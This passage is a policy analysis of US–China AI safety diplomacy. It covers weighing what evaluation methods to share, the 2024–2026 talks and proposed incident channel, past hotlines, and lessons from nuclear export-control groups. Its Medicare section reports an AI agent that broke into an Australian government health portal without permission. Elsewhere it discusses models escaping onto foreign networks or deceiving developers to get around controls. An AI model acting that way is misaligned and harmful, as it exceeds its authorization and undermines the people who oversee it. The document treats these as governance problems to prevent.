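1. Divide the request into parts. "Methods" could mean a template for reporting results, the design of a trial that compares beginners working with and without the model, the test questions, the techniques for drawing out the model's full abilities, or detailed results.

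2. Name the decision that each part could improve. The Chinese institute might discover a danger before a company releases a model for anyone to download. If no one there can influence the release, the safety gain is much smaller.

3. Find out what is already public, in both languages. Repeating a published method leaks almost nothing. Telling the other side which published methods actually work can leak quite a lot, because it saves them from trying the rest. The Jeremiah panel thought that stolen information had helped China in much the same way.

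4. Work out who could misuse the rest. A state with its own biologists probably wouldn't need an AI test to make a weapon. The greater worry is that test materials could reach a terrorist group, or reveal which diseases a country is poorly prepared for.

5. Compare the gain with the leak:

Net value = (p × G) − (q × L)

Here p is the chance that sharing changes a decision, and G is the harm this would prevent. L is the harm that the recipient or someone else could do with the information, and q is the chance that sharing makes the difference, because they wouldn't have found it in time by themselves. The following figures are invented:

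| Part of the request | Expected gain (p × G) | Expected leak (q × L) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report template | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Trial design | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 18 |
| Techniques for drawing out abilities | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.5 × 120 = 60 | −40 |
| Test questions | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | −50 |
| Detailed results | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.4 × 300 = 120 | −110 |

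The American institute should share the template and the trial design and withhold the rest. If someone later publishes the techniques for drawing out abilities, q might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, which would reduce the expected leak to 6 and make the techniques worth sharing. AI techniques become public quickly. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which once greatly improved models' performance and which some developers now build into their products. An institute should therefore review its refusals every few months.

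6. Look for a narrower version of whatever fails. Each institute could test its own country's models with its own secret questions, following the shared trial design, and tell the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed line. Keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training models on them and so inflating the scores. The drawback is that neither side can check the other's answer. They could practise first on an openly available model that both have tested, and investigate any disagreement.

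7. Get written permission for the exchange, and keep a record of what each side gave and learned. The laboratories had official approval in the 1990s, but when the accusations came they had no agreed account of the benefits to set against them. The institutes could sign a short statement every year, while both governments are still willing to say that the work is legal and useful.

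## The US–China AI talks and the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and their second more than two years later. By December 2026 the talks had produced one sentence about nuclear weapons that both governments published, an agreement to keep meeting, and a promise to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could be the most important of the three, but earlier hotlines between the two countries often failed when needed.

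### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator.

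The United States put technology officials in charge of its delegation, while China chose a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States. After the day's talks, American officials said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance. The delegations issued no joint statement.

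Officials were still discussing a second round in August 2024, but none had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government has fully explained why. China had little reason to keep attending safety talks that left out its main complaint, American controls on chip exports, which the United States wouldn't negotiate. The American election in November also gave Beijing a reason to wait and see who it would be negotiating with.

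### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words, so neither could easily deny it later.

The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises, and in May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to match them. China gave up very little by matching them, so the commitment was shallow by the measure that Downs and colleagues use. There is no sign that China had planned to let a computer launch its missiles, and its leaders have always kept tight personal control of nuclear weapons.

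The commitment also leaves out the uses of AI that are more likely to cause trouble. A president could make the final decision on the advice of an AI system that had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack, and both governments would still have kept their word. Outsiders also can't check whether the commitment is being kept. Its main value is that later negotiators can extend the agreed wording, for example to cover the warning systems used to judge whether an attack is under way.

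### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

The Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The officials in charge did not meet until four months later. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to a Chinese delegation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

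China was slow to confirm what had happened. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in New York only as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 24 September a commerce ministry spokesperson said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) ("Commerce ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI"). When a reporter asked the foreign ministry the same day whether China had agreed to a dialogue and an emergency line, as Bessent had said, spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* (2026) ("Has China agreed to set up a US–China AI safety dialogue?").

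At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published its list of results late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own on Saturday. The two leaders signed no separate AI agreement, so the agreement consists of these two lists. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the whole Chinese list.

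| Point | White House | China | Does the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it | Slightly: in the American version it already exists |
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | Possibly, if anyone takes the American term literally |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same | No |
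| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Slightly: the Chinese version rules out October |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Yes, because neither defines an incident |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed replacing it with "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's list, published the next day, kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people at almost everything. If a lawyer read "SI incidents" that way, the channel would cover none of the accidents that today's models can cause. The White House clearly means AI in general, but negotiators should put that definition in writing.

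The lists resemble each other so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The agreement is thin, though, because neither list gives a date for opening the channel, an office to run it or the events it covers. Xinhua's list adds a separate item for the armed forces, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Beijing eventually praised the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026) ("When will the US–China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?") reports that on 8 October the foreign ministry again declined to say when officials would meet or how senior they would be, and referred a reporter to the responsible department. The ministry most likely declined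 because He Lifeng's trade team runs these talks and the ministry, which led the Chinese side in Geneva, apparently doesn't speak for them.

### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him putting this in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

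These are three different rules. The first would cover a ship's automatic gun that fires at an incoming missile faster than any sailor could react. The other two probably wouldn't, because one defensive shot isn't a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" the two countries affirmed in Lima, because an officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in an hour is involved in each decision but may control none of them.

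The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not confirm the understanding:

| Point | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | Both presidents agreed | Xi said it to Trump |
| What it covers | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| What should happen | Humans must be involved | AI "always remains under human control" |
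| What follows | No next step | More communication to guard against safety risks |

Xi's remark is compatible with what Bessent described, and China has never publicly defended fully autonomous warfare, so Bessent may well have summarized the conversation fairly. But Xinhua reported other points as agreed by both sides, including a plan for "strategic stability", and did not report this one as agreed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither government had explained how the rule would work. For now, a designer should treat Bessent's account as an American report of a private understanding. The Lima sentence is narrower but firmer, because both governments published it.

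It is also unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session of experts. On 24 November a photo caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"), an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next round as set for November. The officials may have met without announcing it, the presidents' conversation may have counted as the exchange, or the exchange may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in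 Miami.

### Why earlier hotlines went unanswered

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998. In May 1999, after NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to find anyone in Beijing who would talk to him, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

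The two defence ministries opened their own line in 2008. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. The Chinese defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

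The equipment worked each time. One reason for the silence is that few Chinese officials are authorized to speak for their government in a crisis. An officer who answers the telephone can say nothing useful until the party leadership has settled its position, and the leaders may still be waiting for facts from local commanders who have reasons to slant them. Not answering is safer for the officer than saying something the leaders later contradict.

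Beijing has also cut off communication to show anger, as when it suspended several kinds of military contact after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. American officials see a hotline as a safety measure that should be most reliable when relations are worst, while Chinese officials have tended to treat contact as something the other side earns by good behaviour. Some Chinese strategists also argue that a dependable crisis line would make American patrols near China's coast less dangerous and therefore more frequent.

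That last objection is weaker for AI. The patrols are something the United States does to China, but a company in either country could cause an AI accident, and China might need the warning as much as the United States would. The lack of authority is a bigger worry, and it could affect Washington too. An American official who learned that a company had lost control of a model might wait for approval from the White House, the company's lawyers and several agencies before telling Beijing.

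The line between Washington and Moscow has a better record. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders had time to choose their words and translators had time to translate them accurately. Operators on each side sent test messages every hour. During the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the ship, not to join the war. The message was short and factual, and it explained a movement that Soviet forces could see but might misread.

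### What the 1998 maritime agreement achieved

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998, provides for regular meetings rather than a hotline. At these meetings, officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement contains no rules on how close a ship or plane may come to another, and no procedure for an emergency.

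The agreement neither prevented the 2001 collision nor helped much in the days that followed. The two sides used it that September to hold a special meeting in Guam about avoiding another collision. At meetings for years afterwards, American officers kept trying to discuss how pilots and captains should behave, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss whether American surveillance flights should be there at all.

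Still, the meetings continued long enough to be useful. In 2014 the two ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and on giving notice of major military activities, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Officers who had spent years arguing about particular encounters knew which situations the rules had to cover. But China did not attend a meeting in December 2020, and in August 2022 it cancelled the talks altogether. They resumed in April 2024.

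The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before. American officials reported a marked drop after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. Much of that drop came before the maritime meetings restarted, and this is another case of the screening problem, because the same improvement in relations probably explains both the drop and the renewed military talks.

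The agreement also suggests how long such negotiations can realistically take. It took 16 years to get from the first document to agreed rules for ships, and the 2001 collision happened in between. AI officials will have to write their definitions much sooner, because the models those definitions cover may be obsolete within a year.

### Designs for the AI channel

The fullest public description of what China wants from the channel is a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The post appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"). A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had very little time in September, so they planned to discuss the details in November. According to the post, they must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which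 model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

Bessent has described the channel more loosely, as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents". The Chinese version is more demanding, at least as written. A post by a media account doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but American negotiators could quote it to their counterparts and ask for a draft.

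| Choice | Minimal design | Stronger design | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it | The offices that run the trade talks | Duty officers day and night, with engineers on call | The officers may have to wait for permission |
| What triggers a notice | A "serious" incident, left undefined | A short list of events, with examples | The company may not have told its own government |
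| What the notice contains | Whatever the caller decides | A fixed form in both languages | The sender may leave out the important part |
| What follows | Nothing agreed | A receipt within hours, an update within days, a later review | The receiver may treat the notice as an admission of guilt |

The Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, has argued that neither government can staff the incident channel from a body that has both technical expertise and the authority to act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but has worked with companies mainly through voluntary agreements. The Treasury has influence with the president but few AI engineers. In China, many of the best testers work for the institutions that make up CnAISDA, which can't give orders. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, comes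 closer to combining expertise and authority, because it draws on technical institutes and can order an AI service off the market. But its main job is controlling information, and it wasn't designed to report accidents to other countries.

Neither government needs to create a new agency to open an incident channel. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which send and receive standard notices around the clock. The American centre is in the State Department. Its staff make sure messages arrive and rely on experts elsewhere for the facts, so they don't need to be weapons designers. An AI centre could work the same way if its duty officers had advance written authority to acknowledge a message, call the right engineer at any hour, and confirm whether an event was under investigation.

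The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, to which both countries belong, offers one model for deciding what triggers a notice. Governments wrote it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which Moscow had admitted only after detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation. A state must give notice when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. An accident contained within the plant doesn't require notice. A similar rule for AI would cover a model that escapes onto foreign networks, stolen model files that a third party could use for an attack, or an agent that breaks into another country's systems. It would exclude most embarrassing failures inside a laboratory, which a company would not willingly let its government report to a rival.

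It is harder to judge whether an event will cross a border when it involves software than when it involves radiation, which drifts with the wind. A copied model can be in fifty countries within an hour. The list of reportable events should therefore include some that have not yet caused harm, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights.

The nuclear convention calls for a notice to give the time, place and likely cause of an accident, the nature of the release, and the protective measures taken. An AI notice could give the time, the kind of system, the networks affected, whether the event is still going on, and what the receiver should do in the next 24 hours. It should leave out how the model bypassed its safeguards, at least until someone has reviewed that information.

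The receiver should at least confirm that it has the message. It could also promise not to quote a notice publicly for an agreed period, because a government that expects its warnings to be made public right away will stop sending them. Yuyuan Tantian's demand for consequences when a government fails to report is sensible in principle, but if the penalty is harsh, a government that is already late to report could hide the incident permanently. A short explanation at the next meeting may be the most either side will accept.

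*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Hourly tests of the Washington–Moscow hotline created such a habit and quickly showed if one end had stopped answering. A weekly test message that required a reply would do the same for an AI incident channel and cost almost nothing. If either government stopped replying, perhaps after a quarrel over Taiwan or spying, the other would know before it needed the channel.

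### The Medicare portal as a test case

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age. The United States and China have published no criteria for their incident channel, so the best way to judge whether it would have handled this case is to borrow existing criteria.

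| Criteria | Would the break-in count? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Probably not, since nobody died or was injured | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| A rule modelled on the nuclear accident convention | Yes for Australia, probably not for China | Immediately |
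| "Serious loss of control", from the Chinese proposal | It depends on a definition that doesn't exist yet | Not agreed |

California's law requires developers to report loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The public facts of the Medicare case don't clearly fit either category. The European code, which OpenAI has signed but which has no force in Australia, has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches. An uninvited entry into a government health portal could qualify, though a company could argue that the effects were too minor for it to count as serious.

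Under a five-day reporting rule, the warning could have come in June. If OpenAI had recognised the break-in on 15 June, a date chosen only for illustration, it would have had to tell an American agency by 20 June. If officials had then taken two days to check the report, Australia could have heard on 22 June instead of in September. But the five days begin only when the company understands what its agent has done. If its monitoring had missed the event for weeks, even a perfect hotline between governments would have carried no warning during that time. The channel can be no faster than the reporting duty behind it, so a government that wants prompt notices has to require its own companies to report first.

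China was not a victim, so Washington would have had no strong reason to notify Beijing immediately. Letting Beijing learn of the break-in first would also have seriously insulted Australia, an ally. The affected country should always hear before anyone else. A later notice could still have been useful if it warned China that a certain kind of agent was entering government websites without permission. Chinese developers were building similar agents and could have checked their own.

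From that notice, a rival could learn that an American agent was able to get into a foreign government's portal, which would give it some idea of the agent's abilities. It could also use the delay between the event and the notice to judge how well the company watched its agents. Details of the entry might help an attacker use the same route into that portal, or into similar ones, before anyone had closed it. A notice that gave only the type of system, the type of target and a recommended check would reveal much less. Most of this was public by November, so the rival would mainly have gained by learning it earlier.

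If the same agent had entered a Chinese hospital's records, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company and concluded that American intelligence was behind it. A notice within hours could have offered another explanation before Beijing retaliated. The same applies if a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital's records, and American officials would be at least as quick to suspect the Chinese state.

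The receiver would have good reason to doubt such a notice, since a government would also say "our agent did it by accident" after a failed spying operation. So the sender should include facts the receiver can check, such as the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and the accounts it opened. Hospital staff could compare these with their own logs. A sender that volunteers a complete list, including entries the hospital had missed, is more believable than one that admits only what investigators have found, though matching logs wouldn't prove that the intrusion was accidental.

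### The case for and against the talks

The former American officials in Chow's report argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances in AI, its risks and its vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but describing China's vulnerabilities as a benefit of the talks also gives China a reason to send people who say little. The former officials' case would be stronger if they named a decision that the insight would improve, such as whether to treat a new Chinese model as a threat to American networks.

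Reducing misreadings is probably the better reason for the talks. Bessent has said that the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the hospital example shows how such a misunderstanding could start. Both governments would benefit at the same time, even if they didn't trust each other or agree about chips.

Doubters are correct so far that the talks restrain nobody. No American or Chinese company is known to have delayed a model because of them. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Lima sentence probably described what both countries were already doing, and only one government publicly backs the Shenzhen understanding. Contrary to what doubters say, the talks also carry some risks. A dialogue can make governments feel that they have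 dealt with a danger when they have only discussed it, and either government can threaten to cancel it to win something else.

An incident channel is supposed to bring a faster response, so restraint is the wrong test of it. A fairer test is whether officials have done the groundwork, which means naming an office in each government to answer, requiring each country's companies to report serious incidents to that office, and sending a test message and receiving a reply. On 10 November, seven weeks after the agreement in Washington, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

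American states might move faster than Washington. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could try out arrangements first. Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, and the state already requires incident reports from them, so it could supply the domestic half of the system. It couldn't handle communication with China, because foreign policy belongs to the federal government and Beijing would want to know that a warning about a runaway model came with Washington's authority.

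## What to offer a rival, and whether to hold out for full membership

If Washington ever agrees to discuss its chip controls with Beijing, it will have to decide how much, if at all, to relax them in return for partial commitments. Relaxing them in exchange for a working incident channel, or for a promise not to release dangerous models, might lead to real restraint, but it might also leave Beijing with no reason to accept anything more.

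### How a reward can remove the reason to join

A rival judges each offer by its reward less its burden. It prefers full membership only when:

Reward for full membership − its burden > reward for the lighter deal − its burden

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Lighter deal | Full membership | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighter deal pays well | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Takes the lighter deal |
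| The host cuts that reward | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Joins fully |
| Same cut, but full inspections would expose military secrets | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 14 = −4 | Takes the lighter deal |
| Same secrets, and the host offers almost nothing | 1 − 2 = −1 | 10 − 14 = −4 | Stays out |

Cutting the reward for partial participation can push a rival into full membership or out of the regime. Which one happens depends on how much the rival dislikes the full obligations, and the host usually has to guess this. The groups that coordinate export controls have faced this choice several times, most often over China and India.

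### China's two applications in 2004

Seven states created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975, after India had tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Its members follow common guidelines on nuclear exports. Like the MTCR, the group is voluntary and decides by consensus. Its most important rule, adopted in 1992, bars nuclear trade with any state other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless that state puts all its nuclear activities under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which involve inspections and accounting.

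The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China on 28 May 2004. China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime that July, and the regime's members failed to agree on its bid in October. A year later they decided not to consider the bid.

The American government was divided even over the NSG. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reports that some officials testified publicly that China's nuclear exports and controls had improved enough for admission, while others, including John Bolton, then the under secretary for arms control, privately opposed it. China had insisted on finishing a promised reactor deal with Pakistan, which the group's rules would otherwise have forbidden. Gary Milhollin, an American arms-control advocate, asked what China was giving up if it could still supply Pakistan. Supporters pointed to trade, since China planned to spend up to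 $35 billion on 30 power reactors within a decade, and Washington had tied American nuclear sales to China's export record and membership.

Zaborsky also favoured admitting China to the MTCR. Dozens of American sanctions had achieved little because most of the Chinese companies they targeted did no business with Americans, whereas companies with a share in joint space projects would have something to lose. Members would also learn more about China's missile industry. The group had already relaxed its standards to admit Russia and Ukraine.

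Opponents of admitting China expected it to cheat, or to read the rules as narrowly as it had read its earlier pledges. Because the group decides by consensus, one reluctant member could also block tighter controls. Members would also have to decide whether to share sensitive information with a government whose companies they suspected.

By 2005, the main objection was China's enforcement. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* found the country's rules close to international standards but poorly enforced. China published almost no figures on refused licences or prosecutions, and the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked equipment to scan vehicles. The same article calls China's compliance "bargain-embedded", meaning that China obeyed the rules narrowly and in exchange for something. After the United States sanctioned the arms company NORINCO in December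 2004, for example, the company offered to create an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused. I think that was a mistake if officials could have made the relief temporary, because critics said Chinese companies lacked such programmes.

### China's conduct inside one group and outside the other

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it told the members that an older agreement with Pakistan allowed it to supply a second power reactor at Chashma, some small research reactors, and their fuel. By 2010 it was preparing to sell two more power reactors. Hibbs (2010), in *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, wrote that China could ask for an exemption, claim that the old agreement covered the sale, or ignore the guidelines, which are not binding. China and Pakistan presented the reactors as a continuation of a 1985 accord, according to World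 Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship*. American officials replied that the sale went beyond what China had declared when it joined.

China went ahead, and in 2013 it agreed to supply another two reactors despite objections from the United States and others (Curtis 2013, *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules*). In February 2015 a Chinese official confirmed that China had helped build six reactors in Pakistan, according to News Nation's *China continues to sell nuclear reactors to Pak*. These power reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so the sales weakened the group's rule without giving Pakistan material for bombs.

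After the MTCR rejected it, China kept the missile export regulations it had issued in 2002 and brought more of its control lists into line with international ones, according to Huang (2012), in *Bridging the gap*. Chinese companies apparently did not trade in complete missiles but, by American accounts, still traded in components.

Chinese officials told Huang privately that being rejected had put them off applying to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They also said that China had little to gain from applying because its rules already roughly matched the group's weapons list. That second reason may have been an excuse, since China's list of dual-use goods still had gaps, but a government that has been turned down once has an obvious reason not to risk it again.

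In both cases Pakistan was the main exception to China's restraint, and membership of the NSG didn't change that. The comparison can't show much more, because members admitted China to the group where its record was already better, another instance of screening. Membership did change what other states could do about the reactors. They could question China at a meeting and cite a 2004 declaration against it. They also had to worry that China would leave the group if they pressed too hard, and Hibbs thought its departure would be dangerous because its share of the nuclear trade was growing.

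The prospect of admission may have achieved more than either admission or refusal. China issued its missile regulations and published its first full account of its non-proliferation policy in the two years before it applied, though it was also under other pressures, including American sanctions. Still, existing members have the best chance of getting new laws from an applicant while a decision is pending, and they lose much of that leverage once they say yes or give a final no.

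### What India gave for its waiver

India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Full membership would have meant giving up its weapons, which no plausible reward would have persuaded it to do. In 2005 the United States offered it civil nuclear trade anyway. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under pressure from Washington and others, exempted India from its rule requiring international safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities.

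Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, lists the commitments that the waiver mentions. India would:

- separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil plants under IAEA safeguards
- sign an additional protocol giving the IAEA wider access
- not transfer the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce bomb material
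- run export controls and follow the NSG's guidelines
- continue its voluntary halt in nuclear testing
- work towards a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

India put 14 of its 22 power reactors in the civil group and promised to put all future power reactors there too. On that basis, Pacific Forum (2019) expected safeguards to eventually cover about 90 per cent of India's facilities.

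Critics objected that the waiver mentioned these promises without making trade depend on them. It had no clause ending trade if India tested again, and it provided for consultation among suppliers rather than a regular review of India's compliance. American law would have cut off American exports after a test, but Squassoni pointed out that other countries could have kept selling. Before the decision, the Carnegie Endowment (2008) argued that India should accept a cut-off if it was serious about not testing. Critics also feared that imported fuel for the civil reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

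Some Indians thought their country had given too much. Rediff's *India's ever-shifting nuclear goalpost* argued that the waiver drew India into the NPT in all but name. When the NSG tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, Indian media and opposition parties called this a reversal of the 2008 deal, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. A waiver invites this dispute if it doesn't specify whether later rules apply to the country receiving it.

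Critics thought the larger loss was to the treaty, because a state that hadn't given up the right to nuclear weapons got a better deal than states that had. China could also argue that Pakistan should have what India had. Hibbs thought the waiver made it harder for Washington to complain about the Pakistani reactors, and an expert cited in The Express Tribune's *Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG* (2010) thought it had emboldened China to sell them. But Pakistani officials were saying in April 2005, three months before Washington and New Delhi announced their deal, that China wanted to build more reactors, so the waiver gave China a better excuse for sales it already wanted to make.

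In the waiver's favour, India has not tested a nuclear weapon since, though it had not tested one in the ten years before either. The waiver also didn't end India's interest in joining export-control groups. Sood, in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*, says it encouraged India to seek membership of all four main ones. India joined the MTCR in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, in 2018. The NSG is the only one that still has not admitted it.

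So India still had reason to go further after being rewarded for partial participation, at least where that was compatible with keeping its weapons. It is hard to argue that holding out for full membership would have brought India into the NPT. The deal's main drawback was a weaker bargaining position towards other countries. If an AI regime gives one power a special exemption, the next applicant is likely to cite it.

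### How one member can block the rest

China has used its membership in the NSG to keep India out. At the 2016 plenary in Seoul, it lobbied against India's bid on the ground that India was outside the NPT, according to India TV. It couldn't do the same in the MTCR, which admitted India that month, because China wasn't a member. If the MTCR had accepted China's application in 2004, India might still be outside both groups.

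Smaller members can also obstruct. In 2015 Italy held up India's entry to the MTCR while India was prosecuting two Italian marines over the deaths of two fishermen, a matter unrelated to missiles. In the NSG, objections from several countries, most recently Turkey and South Africa, helped prolong the argument over enrichment technology to seven years. In 2009 the Group of Eight began applying the draft rules among themselves without waiting for the NSG to agree.

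The safest arrangement for an AI body would let a large majority update technical rules and admit new members, and let any group of members adopt stricter rules together. If the founders insist on consensus, they should admit the United States and China on the same day. Otherwise, whichever joins first could veto the other's admission over an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan or trade.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

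Instead of buying participation, members can make it unpleasant to stay out. Economists have worked out the theory mostly for climate change.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked which agreements countries would keep when no world government can make them. An agreement is self-enforcing, in Barrett's sense, if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A simple version of the problem has ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If all ten act for the common good, each cuts 10:

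Gain to each member = 100 − 10²/2 = 50

If one country leaves, the other nine find it worth cutting only 9 units each, and the deserter cuts 1:

Gain to the deserter = 81 + 1 − 1²/2 = 81.5

Members do better by leaving, so the agreement shrinks until only three remain, each gaining 11.5. Barrett found that self-enforcing agreements tend to attract many members only when cooperation would add little to what countries would do anyway. Downs and colleagues found something similar about depth.

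William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed penalising non-members to give countries a reason to join. Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus modelled 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of only a few per cent was enough to get nearly every region to join. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not sustain a large club, because staying out and paying the tariff was cheaper.

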